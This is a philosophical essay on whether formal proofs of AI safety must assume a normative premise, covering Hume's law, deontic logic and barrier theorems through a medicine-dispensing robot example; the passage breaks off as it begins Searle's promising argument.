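# The is-ought gap in formal statements of AI alignment

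## What is a formal statement of alignment, and where does an "ought" enter it?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue goals that people endorse, without causing serious harm. Most of this work is experimental. Researchers train a system, test it for failures and train it again. A smaller part aims at mathematical proof. A formal statement of alignment is a claim that some AI system behaves well, written in language precise enough for a mathematician or computer to prove or refute it.

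The is-ought gap, a much older idea from moral philosophy, is the apparent impossibility of deriving a conclusion about how things ought to be from premises that concern only how things are. It matters for formal statements of alignment because saying that a system "behaves well" is a judgement about how it ought to act. If the gap is real, any proof of that judgement must include an "ought" among its premises.

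### Proofs and what they carry

A proof is a sequence of formal statements, the last of which is the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom, which the prover assumes and does not derive, or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B". The mathematician David Hilbert made this idea of proof rigorous about a hundred years ago, and *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition.

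*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gives a small example of a proof. The first premise is that Mary loves Tom, and the second is that whenever one person loves another, the second person loves the first. The conclusion is that Tom loves Mary. Applying the second premise to Mary and Tom gives "if Mary loves Tom, then Tom loves Mary", and the conclusion follows from this and the first premise.

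The two premises entail the conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true in every possible case where the premises are true. Logicians call a mathematically specified case a model, a term unrelated to "AI model". Here a model is a set of people and a record of who loves whom. Without the premise about symmetry, the entailment fails, because a single countermodel is enough to refute it, such as one in which Mary loves Tom but Tom does not love Mary.

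The premise about symmetry is false of actual people, but the proof is still valid. A proof guarantees that the conclusion is true if the premises are, but it provides no evidence for the premises.

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks every step of a formal proof. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant in which people write precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's trustworthiness rests on the core program that checks proofs, which its chief architect, de Moura (2026), calls a small trusted kernel in *Lean*. Other programs can check the same proofs independently. Lean does not check whether the names in a proof match their ordinary meanings. If a programmer defines "safe" as "weighs less than two kilograms", Lean will accept a proof that a robot under that weight is safe.

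### The usual shape of a safety theorem

How would one prove that an AI system is safe? *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper that proposes a family of engineering strategies for the purpose, sets out three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification is the formal statement of what the system must do or avoid. The verifier is whatever produces the guarantee, ideally a formal proof, otherwise a bound on the probability of failure. Add a description of the system itself, and the theorem has this form:

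*System A, acting in a world that fits model W, satisfies specification S.*

The world model is needed because most harms happen outside the computer. Without one, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, but they usually care about what those outputs lead to. World models can be wrong, though engineers can sometimes bound the effect of the error. Suppose they have proved that a system meets its specification over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then, the paper notes, they should believe that the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

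Engineers routinely write specifications for robots that must not collide with anything. It is harder to specify that a system must never take an action that may plausibly harm a human, because this requires formal definitions of harm and causation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that neither is easy to formalise in general.

The theorem in italics, read literally, contains no "ought". It is a mathematical statement about A, W and S, like a statement about triangles. The "ought" enters when somebody reads "satisfies S" as "is safe" or "behaves well". That step is easy to miss, particularly if the programmer has named S "safety".

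### Hume's complaint

The philosopher David Hume complained of a very similar step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in a passage that Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* quotes in full. He says that in every system of morality he has met, the author first reasons in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs. Then, suddenly, every sentence has an "ought" or "ought not" where there used to be an "is" or "is not". Hume calls the change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance. He argues that an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation". The author must therefore explain how it can be deduced from statements that are entirely different from it, which to Hume "seems altogether inconceivable".

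Philosophers now usually compress this into Hume's law, the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions. This thesis is stronger than the passage, in which Hume asks for an explanation and doubts that anyone has one. It is also controversial. Russell lists Karl Popper and R. M. Hare among those who have endorsed some form of the law, and Philippa Foot, John Searle and Alasdair MacIntyre among those who have rejected some form of it. The logician Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe are on both lists. Prior defended a version in 1949 and attacked one in 1960, and Anscombe did both in 1958.

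The law is only that facts alone do not entail an "ought". It leaves open whether there are moral truths and whether people can know them. Facts still matter to ethics, because anyone deciding how much of a drug to give needs to know what the drug does.

### Which statements are normative?

A descriptive statement is about how things are, were or will be, including what people want or approve of. A normative statement is about what is good, bad, required, permitted or forbidden. Most sentences are easy to classify, but the ones that matter for AI often require closer reading.

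"Most people think lying is wrong" is descriptive. A survey could settle it, and it could be true even if lying were fine. "The ward's rules forbid a second dose before noon" is also descriptive, because a nurse can agree that the rulebook says this and still think the rule is bad. The same goes for "the patient wants the dose". These statements are about norms or wishes, so they are easy to mistake for norms.

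"The dose is safe" can be a descriptive or a normative statement. A pharmacist may mean only that the dose falls below a number in a table, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Words such as "cruel" and "harm" seem to describe and evaluate at once. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats "harm" as a vague predicate, with edge cases where people dispute whether anyone has suffered harm. "Harm" is vague, but that is probably only part of the trouble. "Tall" is vague too, and where to draw the line for it isn't an ethical question. People who argue about whether a lie harmed someone who never found out are often arguing about what is bad for a person.

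A rough test is whether two people could agree on every measurement and every survey and still disagree about the sentence, without either of them misusing a word. If they could, the sentence is probably normative, at least in part. The test is imperfect because vague words can also allow this kind of disagreement, and philosophers who think that moral facts are natural facts of some kind would not accept it as neutral.

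### A logic with "ought" in it

Ordinary logic has symbols for "not", "and" and "if … then". Deontic logic adds the operators O, for "it ought to be that", and P, for "it is permitted that". The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made it a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. The version that became the benchmark is called standard deontic logic, although Parent, van der Torre and Sun, in *Standard Deontic Logic*, call "standard" a misnomer because another system had replaced it by the end of the 1960s.

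Only one of the operators needs to be basic. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, so Pp is short for "not O(not p)". Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

O gets its meaning from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. For each world, a model marks at least one world as ideal, meaning that everything in it is as it ought to be, judged from the starting world. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, and "it is permitted that p" is true if p holds in at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006, last revised November 2026) calls the ideal worlds "acceptable", a more modest word.

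Standard deontic logic takes over all the tautologies of ordinary logic, together with the rule that A and "if A then B" yield B. It adds two axioms and one rule:

- **O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).** If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- **Op → Pp.** Whatever is obligatory is permitted. Obligations therefore never conflict.
- **From a proof of p, infer Op.** Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory.

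Together, the added rule and the first axiom imply that if a nurse ought to read the chart and wash her hands, then she ought to read the chart. "If she reads the chart and washes her hands, she reads the chart" is a tautology, so by the added rule it is obligatory. The first axiom then implies that if doing both is obligatory, so is reading the chart. Parent and colleagues use this argument to derive Op from O(p and q).

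Op (p is obligatory) does not imply p, because people break their obligations, and p does not imply Pp (p is permitted), because forbidden things happen.

The added rule applies only to statements that someone has proved, and Bringsjord and colleagues warn against reading it as turning every "is" into an "ought". Under the rule, "the patient is in pain" implies nothing about whether she ought to be. The rule does yield some odd obligations that need no factual premises, such as "it ought to be that the patient either is or is not in pain". But this obligation holds whichever worlds are ideal, so it rules out no conduct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule mostly as a technical convenience. Hume's law has to set such empty cases aside. "The system behaves well" is not one of them, since a system can fail to behave well.

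### A robot that dispenses medicine

For AI, the thesis is that a theorem whose conclusion is "the system behaves well" needs at least one normative axiom, which is a normative statement that the proof assumes and does not derive. An example, with invented numbers, is a bedside robot that gives a painkiller to one patient.

| Line | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot releases a dose only if at least four hours have passed since the last one. | Descriptive: the system |
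| 2 | If the robot leaves at least four hours between doses, the drug in the patient's blood stays below 10 milligrams per litre. | Descriptive: the world model |
| 3 | The drug in the patient's blood stays below 10 milligrams per litre. | Descriptive: follows from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A dispensing robot behaves well if the drug in its patient's blood stays below 10 milligrams per litre. | **Normative: assumed** |
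| 5 | The robot behaves well. | Normative: follows from 3 and 4 |

Lines 1 to 3 are a complete safety theorem in the usual form, and the condition in line 3 is the specification. None of these lines is normative. Line 2 may be false, since a nurse might give the same drug by hand, but that would be a factual mistake about the ward, and blood tests would reveal it.

Line 4 is a bridge premise, an assumed statement linking facts to norms, and it is a bad one. A robot with a jammed hatch never releases a dose, so line 1 is true of it, and line 4 then implies that it behaves well, even while the patient is in agony. Every step of the proof is still valid. A blood test could not reveal the flaw, because the flaw is that line 4 leaves out something that matters.

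An engineer would repair the specification by requiring that a patient in pain get her dose within, say, ten minutes of becoming eligible for it. Someone then has to decide whether cost can justify a delay. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine a hospital robot whose patient needs a very costly drug for extreme pain, in a hospital that is short of funds. Under one of the ethical codes they consider, the robot ought to delay the drug to save resources, while under another it ought not to. The codes need not differ on any fact about the patient, the drug or the budget.

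Line 4 could easily be derived instead of assumed. An ethicist might start from "carers ought to prevent overdoses and relieve pain" and add facts about pharmacology to reach an improved version of line 4. But the general principle would then be the normative axiom, so the derivation would still assume an "ought".

The ideal-worlds picture shows why the proof fails without the normative premise. Suppose two models contain the same two worlds, one where the patient gets her dose and one where she does not. The facts in each world are the same in both models, but the ideal world is the one with the dose in the first model and the one without it in the second. "It ought to be that she gets the dose" is therefore true in the first model and false in the second, while every statement without O or P has the same truth value in both. So no list of these facts entails the "ought".

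This demonstration covers only one case, and a critic can fairly object that the semantics favours Hume from the start, because it lets the modeller choose the ideal worlds without regard to the facts. Someone who believes that pain is necessarily bad would reject the second model. The thesis needs a more general defence, and logicians have tried to provide one with barrier theorems, which are proofs that premises of one kind never entail conclusions of another, apart from stated exceptions.

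### Why it matters more now

For a long time, the main obstacle was producing the proof. In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* still described formal verification as hard to produce even for relatively simple programs. De Moura reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input.

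On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. The company said the models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, as reported in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. In the same month, Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) listed Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have a formal proof.

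As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work lies in choosing what to prove. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) has the verifier check the proof and leaves the human to check whether it proves the right statement, adding that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Fermat's Last Theorem suits this arrangement well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that Andrew Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. The theorem, however, fits on one line, which a person can compare with its Lean version.

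Even in mathematics, the comparison can go wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, can blow up. The researchers found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. They object to the translation, because Lean's approval of the formal proof does not show that a different argument in English is correct.

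Mathematicians have an agreed claim to translate, such as Fermat's, but there is no agreed sentence for "the system behaves well". Whoever formalises it has to decide what line 4 should be before Lean can check anything.

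## Can it be proved that facts alone never yield an "ought"?

The painkiller robot's proof needed line 4 because nothing in lines 1 to 3 was normative. A longer or cleverer argument might still start from facts alone and conclude that the robot behaves well. Checking arguments one at a time can't rule this out, but a barrier theorem could, because it covers every argument of a given kind. The simple version of Hume's law, that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, is false, so any proof needs a different version.

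### Tea and New Zealanders

Arthur Prior refuted the simple version in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's 2023 book of that title, boils Prior's argument down to a dilemma about one sentence:

*Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.*

The sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" provides a counterexample to the law that facts alone never yield an "ought", whether the sentence is normative or descriptive. It follows from "tea-drinking is common in England", because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. If it is normative, a fact about tea has entailed a normative conclusion. If it is descriptive, then it and the descriptive premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

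In *A Farewell to Fragility*, a long critical notice of the same book, Humberstone shows that the dilemma needs only one normative sentence, one descriptive sentence whose negation is also descriptive, and two rules of inference: from A to "A or B", and from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Some logicians reject the second rule, but Humberstone has a variant that does without it, provided that the negation of a descriptive sentence is always descriptive. Putting the tea sentence in a third class of "mixed" sentences doesn't help much either. The law was supposed to rule out inferring normative conclusions from any sentences outside the normative class, and mixed sentences would be outside it.

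Pigden's *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* lists Prior's other examples. If no man is over twenty feet high, then no man over twenty feet high ought to sit in an ordinary chair. If undertakers are church officers, then if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too.

These arguments are valid, but they seem like cheating. Prior's colleague J. M. Shorter complained that such "oughts" are useless to anyone deciding what to do. The two tea arguments also can't both be sound, that is, valid with true premises, because one requires tea-drinking to be common in England and the other requires it not to be. In 1988 the philosopher Karmo built a version of Hume's law on this point, according to which some valid arguments cross the gap trivially but no sound one does.

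### Duties nobody can perform

George Mavrodes found a different kind of counterexample in 1964. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can": if a nurse ought to be at the bedside, she is able to be there. It follows that if she cannot be there, it is not the case that she ought to be. This draws a conclusion about what she ought to do from a premise about what is possible.

This conclusion only denies an obligation, so one might object that it isn't really normative, but Russell points out that the objection fails for other forms of the same principle. Replacing "p" with "not p" and applying the usual definitions gives the conclusion that whatever is necessary is permitted, which grants a permission and contains no negation. Russell also thinks it implausible to call these arguments invalid, given what people ordinarily mean by "entails" when they state the law. The remaining option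 is to accept the entailments and restrict the law so that it no longer forbids them. The restriction then needs a justification beyond the need to exclude these counterexamples.

### No hedgehogs in, no hedgehogs out

Pigden starts from the feeling that the inference is a cheat. The premise "tea-drinking is common in England" also entails "tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Hedgehogs appear in the conclusion but not in the premise, and nobody thinks the inference tells us anything about zoology. It would be just as valid with any other noun in place of "hedgehogs".

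Pigden says that a term occurs vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument if the argument stays valid when the term is replaced throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type. He proves that, in first-order logic, any non-logical term that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises occurs vacuously. First-order logic is the logic of "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some".

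The proof relies on the fact that a valid argument stays valid when one term is replaced by another throughout. If the term appears only in the conclusion, the replacement leaves the premises unchanged, so they also entail the altered conclusion, whatever the new term is. Premises without an "ought" can therefore entail a conclusion with one only if that "ought" is vacuous, meaning that any other term could replace it and the argument would still be valid. The argument that uses the tea sentence as a premise is no exception, because that sentence contains an "ought".

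The proof works only if "ought" is a non-logical word, like "hedgehog", rather than a logical word, like "not". When logicians test an argument for validity, they let the meanings of non-logical words vary but hold those of logical words constant. Deontic logic treats O ("it is obligatory that") as a logical word. In the standard version, it is a theorem that p and not-p are never both obligatory, so this follows from any premises, including purely factual ones. The O in this theorem is not vacuous, because replacing it with "it is possible that" makes the statement false. It can be possible that it will rain and also possible that it won't.

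Pigden responds by denying that deontic logic is logic. He argues that a logical principle has to hold in every conceivable system of morals. But in Greek tragedy, Orestes was obliged to kill his mother, because she had murdered his father, and obliged not to, because she was his mother. Pigden's argument requires only that someone could conceivably be in that position, even if no real person ever is.

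Gerhard Schurz takes the opposite view in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), which Pigden responds to in his paper. Schurz accepts O as a logical word and proves a different theorem for a wide range of logics that combine obligation with possibility. If premises without O entail a conclusion containing O, they also entail every variant made by replacing the predicates governed by O with others. Schurz calls such a conclusion ought-irrelevant. For example, the fact about tea entails that tea-drinking is common or New Zealanders ought to be shot, but it also entails that tea-drinking is common or they ought *not* to be shot. Facts alone therefore never give more support to doing something than to doing the opposite.

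Schurz's theorem applies only to logics without bridge principles. These are bridge premises built into the logic as axioms in which the same letter appears both inside and outside an O. "Ought implies can" is one, since it links Op to the possibility of p. Schurz examined the two most plausible bridge principles, "ought implies can" and "whatever must be, ought to be". They make some is-ought arguments valid, but only ones that Pigden describes as practically trivial. Whenever the facts entail that something ought to be so in certain circumstances, they also entail that it is so in those circumstances, and nobody needs to be told to do what will happen anyway.

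### Changing what is ideal

Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, noticed that Prior's trick also works against barriers that hardly anyone doubts, such as the principles that facts about particular things never entail a claim about everything and that facts about the past never entail one about the future. For example, "Moore was an Apostle" entails "Moore was an Apostle, or a climate catastrophe will kill billions". This suggested that the general way people had formulated barriers was faulty, and that one repair might fix them all.

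Restall and Russell classified sentences by how their truth responds to changes in a model. A descriptive sentence that is true in a model stays true however one changes which worlds are ideal. A normative sentence is *fragile*, meaning that in every model where it is true, one can make it false by changing the ideal worlds or adding new ones. They proved that no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative one. The tea sentence is neither descriptive nor normative. Its truth depends on which worlds are ideal if tea-drinking is rare, but no change of this kind can make it false if tea-drinking is common.

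Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that this leaves out too much. "Every citizen ought to vote" means that each person either is not a citizen or ought to vote. This makes it another disjunction like the tea example, so the theorem does not cover it, even though it is plainly a moral claim. Vranas also gave a counterexample. "A is necessary" is descriptive by these definitions, but it entails "A is obligatory", because whatever holds in all worlds holds in the ideal ones. Restall and Russell could answer that the language of their proof had no word for "necessary". Schurz objected to that restriction, because a proof about such a language cannot address Mavrodes's case, which requires the word "can".

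Russell's later theorem meets these objections. It begins with any logic that has models, and any relation R between models, which one can think of as a permitted way of changing one model into another. There are two definitions:

- A sentence is *R-breakable* if there is at least one model in which it is true and an R-related model in which it is false.
- A sentence is *R-preserved* if it is not R-breakable, so that no permitted change ever turns it from true to false.

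The same definitions apply to a set of sentences, which counts as true in a model when all its members are. Russell calls the following theorem the Limited General Barrier.

*If a set of premises is R-preserved and a conclusion is R-breakable, the premises do not entail the conclusion, unless every model R-related to a model of the premises is a model of the conclusion.*

For the proof, suppose the "unless" clause does not apply. Then there is a model M in which the premises are true, and a model N, related to M by R, in which the conclusion is false. Since the premises are R-preserved, they are also true in N, so they do not entail the conclusion.

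Different choices of R give different barriers. If R adds new objects to a model, "all ravens are black" is breakable, because one can add a white raven, while "this raven is black" is not. The idea for the "unless" clause came from a barrier concerning the word "I". Russell adapts a story by David Lewis about two gods, one angry and one generous, who each know every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here". Neither can deduce "I am the angry god", because all those truths hold whichever god is speaking. But if they know that all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "if I am a god, I live on a mountain", which is true whoever is speaking. The "unless" clause picks out exactly the cases like this one, where the usual reason for expecting a barrier fails.

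For Hume's law, R relates two models that have the same worlds, the same actual world and the same facts in each world, and can differ only in which worlds are ideal. Each model must have at least one ideal world, and for simplicity the same worlds are ideal whichever world one judges from. A sentence is normative if changing which worlds are ideal in this way can turn it from true to false, and descriptive otherwise. The empty obligations that logic alone supplies contain the word "ought" but are descriptive, because they are true in every model.

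### Running the cases

The painkiller example has two worlds, one with the dose and one without. Suppose the world without the dose is the actual one, and tea-drinking is common in England in both worlds. There are three ways to choose the ideal worlds.

| Sentence | Only the dose world is ideal | Only the no-dose world is ideal | Both are ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the dose. | False | False | False |
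| It is possible that she gets the dose. | True | True | True |
| Tea-drinking is common in England. | True | True | True |
| She ought to get the dose. | True | False | False |
| She is permitted to get the dose. | True | False | True |
| Tea-drinking is common in England, or she ought to get the dose. | True | True | True |

Each of the first three rows is the same in every column. "She ought to get the dose" changes truth value, as before, so it is normative by Russell's definition.

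Changing the ideal worlds also gives a more general result. Let p be any sentence without O or P, and suppose some descriptive premises are true in a model that contains a world where p is false. Making that world the only ideal one keeps the premises true but makes Op false. So in Russell's logic, descriptive premises entail that p ought to be the case only if they entail that p is necessary. For example, they entail that the robot ought to give the dose only if they entail that it does so in every possible world.

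Prior's sentence, in the bottom row, is true three times but still normative, because one breakable case is enough. One such case is a model in which tea-drinking is rare, where the sentence is true if only the dose world is ideal and false if only the no-dose world is. The advantage of breakability over fragility is that it needs only one such case, which also means it correctly classifies "every citizen ought to vote" as normative.

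The argument from tea to the disjunction therefore goes from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion, but it falls under the "unless" clause because the disjunction is true wherever tea-drinking is common, no matter which worlds are ideal. The argument in the other direction starts from the disjunction and "tea-drinking is not common in England". Changing which worlds are ideal can make those premises, taken together, false, so they are not purely descriptive.

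Mavrodes's case works like the tea disjunction. If it is impossible for the patient to get the dose, the model has no world in which she gets it. She doesn't get it in the ideal worlds, whichever those are, so "it is not the case that she ought to get the dose" is true. The argument is valid and its conclusion is normative, but the facts leave no alternatives over which norms could differ.

### Looking at the proofs themselves

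Russell's method works with the cases in which sentences are true or false. In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) studied the shape of proofs instead and reached a related result for four deontic logics. These are standard deontic logic, a variant without the rule that whatever logic can prove is obligatory, and two weaker systems in which obligations can conflict. Logicians devised the two weaker systems in response to puzzles such as Chisholm's paradox.

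A purely descriptive sentence contains no O. A purely normative sentence is built from sentences that begin with O, using "not", "and", "or" and "if". Each line of a proof has a left side and a right side, and it means that if every formula on the left is true, at least one formula on the right is true. In this style of proof, every formula is part of some formula in the last line.

Gratzl and Pavlović's central step is a separation lemma. If a provable line consists only of purely descriptive and purely normative sentences, then either its descriptive part or its normative part is provable by itself. They show this by induction on proof length, checking that each rule preserves the property. The rules for O use only sentences governed by O, so one can drop any descriptive sentences beside them.

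If a proof has facts on the left and a norm on the right, then by the lemma one of the two sides is provable alone. If it is the left side, the facts contradict each other; if it is the right, the norm is already a theorem of the logic and needs no facts. So a consistent set of facts yields only norms that are already theorems of the logic. The same lemma rules out arguments from pure norms to facts.

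"Anna knows that helping people in need is obligatory" entails that helping them *is* obligatory, by the bridge principle that only truths can be known. If statements about what Anna knows are descriptive, this is a valid argument from "is" to "ought". Gratzl and Pavlović restore the barrier by restricting the principle to knowledge whose content includes no "ought". Belief needs no such restriction. People can believe falsehoods, so in these logics even a complete description of what someone believes to be obligatory doesn't entail any obligation.

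Their result is narrower than Russell's in one way, since it excludes mixed sentences and so does not cover Prior's disjunction. They also leave "ought implies can" for later work. But the gap appears in very different logics, including ones without the principles that Pigden finds objectionable, which is reassuring.

### Writing "good" into a proof

Suppose an engineer working in Lean declares a predicate Good, which applies to systems, without defining it, then tries to prove Good(A) from the code of system A and a world model. If none of the axioms mentions Good, Pigden's argument applies. Replacing Good with another predicate would turn a proof that A is good into a proof that A is bad, or that it has any other property. Lean's logic is richer than first-order logic, but the replacement still works, because whatever is proved about an arbitrary predicate holds for any particular one.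 If the replacement is a predicate that is true of nothing, the result is a contradiction, so no such proof exists if the axioms are consistent. The engineer therefore needs an axiom about Good, either line 4 or something like it, which a reader can find by searching for the word.

If the engineer *defines* Good, for instance as "keeps the drug below 10 milligrams per litre", then Good is shorthand for a descriptive phrase, and the theorem doesn't prevent facts from entailing that something is Good. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, distinguishes two claims that are easily confused. Logical autonomy is the claim that logic alone never leads from non-moral premises to moral conclusions. Semantic autonomy is the claim that logic plus true definitions never does so either. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is invalid in pure logic, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers"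 has the same form. It becomes valid when the definition of "bachelor" is added.

Pigden thinks Hume held only the logical claim, because Hume defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". John Searle's attempt to derive an obligation from the act of promising also depends on what words mean. The barrier theorems neither support nor refute any such definition.

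The other option is to use a logic that has O built in, in which case Russell's theorem is the relevant one. The world model then supplies the possible worlds and the facts in them, and the specification, read as a statement of what ought to happen, says which of those worlds are ideal. Somebody has to choose the ideal worlds, because the facts don't determine which they are.

Combining the two carelessly can make whatever the robot provably does "obligatory". Suppose the model contains only worlds that the robot's program can bring about. Anything the engineer proves about the robot then holds in every world, including the ideal ones, and is therefore "obligatory". If the hatch is jammed, the robot provably never gives a dose, so it ought never to give one. Likewise, if a robot provably always overdoses its patients, it ought to overdose them. These derivations are valid, and they fall under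 the "unless" clause. They no longer work once the model includes worlds in which the robot acts differently, which any useful notion of "ought" requires.

### Is it all in the definitions?

A natural objection is that Russell's theorem is trivial. Normative sentences are defined as depending on which worlds are ideal, and descriptive premises as not depending on this, so a barrier between them is unsurprising. Russell replies in her book that simplicity counts in the theorem's favour. In a passage that Humberstone quotes, she says that Hume's law "was never an esoteric mathematical view", but one that people without advanced training could grasp and find persuasive.

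That is fair, but the "unless" clause has its own problem. Every model counts as a trivial change of itself, so for descriptive premises the clause applies exactly when the premises entail the conclusion. Read strictly, the theorem then amounts to "facts do not entail a normative conclusion unless they do". Humberstone warns against defining descriptive premises as those without normative consequences. He accepts that Russell does not do this, but has a somewhat similar qualm about the clause. The useful content is probably the condition the clause describes, that whatever the facts entail must hold under every choice of ideal worlds. This rules out deriving many normative conclusions from facts, including any duty to do what one could fail to do.

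Humberstone also thinks Russell has conceded more to Prior than it seems. Prior wanted to show that nobody can sort *sentences* into two classes with a barrier between them. Russell's book classifies premises as a set, by whether they are descriptive together, and Humberstone regards this as a change of subject. Prior does seem to have been right about the simple law. But the difference hardly matters for a safety proof, because if each axiom is descriptive by itself, no change in the ideal worlds can falsify any of them, so the set is descriptive too.

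A more damaging criticism is that the mathematics isn't specific to norms. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, discuss a closely related theorem by Daniel Singer, which pairs each possible world with a set of norms. They pair each world with an octopus instead, add a word for the favoured octopus, and obtain a "world-octopus gap" by the same proof. The theorem's relevance to the is-ought gap therefore depends on whether it correctly sorts sentences into ethical and descriptive.

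Whether this classification is plausible depends in turn on ethics. Some philosophers hold that certain moral claims are true by virtue of their concepts, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. If so, no admissible set of norms permits such torture, and no change of norms can make the claim false. The claim therefore counts as *descriptive*, which is absurd, since it is obviously moral. Woods and Maguire made this objection in 2017 to the work of Singer and of Restall and Russell, but it also applies to Russell's later theorem. Someone who believed that pain is necessarily bad made the same objection to the painkiller models. Russell accepts part of this objection, granting that a different logic changes which sentences count as normative and may make the classification implausible, although the barrier still holds.

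So the theorem can't settle the dispute with someone who thinks that some moral truths are built into the concepts, but it does show where that person's views have to enter a proof. Excluding every model in which a world full of torture is ideal is a substantive decision, whether or not it is correct. In a formal proof it will appear as an axiom, a definition or a restriction on the models. Pigden wants such decisions to be explicit, from "a motive of candor". He favours a system by Steven Kuhn in which O has no special rules, so anyone who wants the principles of deontic logic must state them as premises. This would also help anyone auditing a safety proof, who could read the moral assumptions in a list instead of extracting them from the semantics.

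### Values may still be facts

The theorems do not support the view that values are not facts, or that moral claims are neither true nor false, though people often draw these conclusions from Hume's law. Pigden points out in his review that Russell's proof treats "ought" the same way as "all" and "will". Nobody infers from the barrier between past and future that predictions have no truth value.

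Pigden had earlier worried that Schurz's version might be different. In deontic logic, the truth of an "ought" depends on the ideal worlds, not the actual one, and perhaps the best explanation is that moral judgements prescribe rather than describe. He later gave up the worry because Schurz's theorem holds just as well for "Smith believes that", and reports of what Smith believes are ordinary factual claims.

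The theorems are also compatible with supervenience, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other respect. If supervenience is true, the non-moral facts fix the moral ones. But a statement linking particular facts to a particular duty would still not be a truth of logic, so a proof that relied on it would have to include it as a premise.

Finally, these theorems are about entailment, and most good reasoning is weaker than that. Records of past weather don't entail that it will rain tomorrow, but forecasters can still have excellent evidence that it will. Facts about pain, or about what people conclude after careful thought, might similarly support an "ought", and showing that they cannot would take a different argument. Such support could give the hospital good reason to believe an improved version of line 4, though the proof would still have to assume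 that line.

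## Can the gap be closed by definition or by an argument from agency?

The barrier theorems leave two possible ways to introduce an "ought", through the meaning of a word or through something every agent has to accept simply because it acts. Philosophers have tried both, and in each attempt some step plays the same role as line 4 in the painkiller robot argument, though it usually doesn't look like a moral assumption.

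### Defining "good"

The engineer defined "Good" as keeping the drug below 10 milligrams per litre. Doing so added no facts about the robot, the drug or the patient, because the proof still works if we replace "Good" with its definition throughout.

Another engineer could define Good as "never runs out of battery" and prove that the same robot is Good, or that it isn't, without contradicting the first engineer, because they are using the same word for different properties. If they then argue about whether the robot is *really* good, neither definition can settle it. The norm comes in when a hospital manager reads "Good" in the theorem as a reason to buy the robot. That manager has accepted line 4, which is not in the proof.

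Some definitions may be correct, and a correct one would entitle the manager to read the theorem that way. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" can't be correctly defined in terms of natural properties, meaning properties that science could study. If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be as pointless as asking whether it is pleasant. But a person who understands both words can sensibly wonder whether a torturer's pleasure is good. Moore thought the same kind of question would stay open for every natural property, and concluded that goodness isn't one.

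Naturalists, who think goodness is a natural property, reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. People who understood the word "water" could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O, and it is. Chemists had to discover this, since nobody could have learned it by reflecting on the word. Goodness might likewise be some natural property, such as whatever makes people flourish. Other naturalists add that even a correct definition can be hard to recognise, so an open question may only show that people haven't thought long enough.

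This seems a good reply to Moore, but the engineer still needs a normative axiom. To prove that a glass of water contains hydrogen, a chemist needs the premise that water contains hydrogen. If we discover in the same way that goodness is identical to some natural property, the engineer must add that identity as a premise. If the identity is instead a matter of meaning, the engineer can write it as a definition, but Lean won't check whether the definition captures what people mean by "good".

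### Five dollars

John Searle tried to do better by starting from an ordinary event. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, argues from what a man called Jones says to what Jones ought to do:

1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
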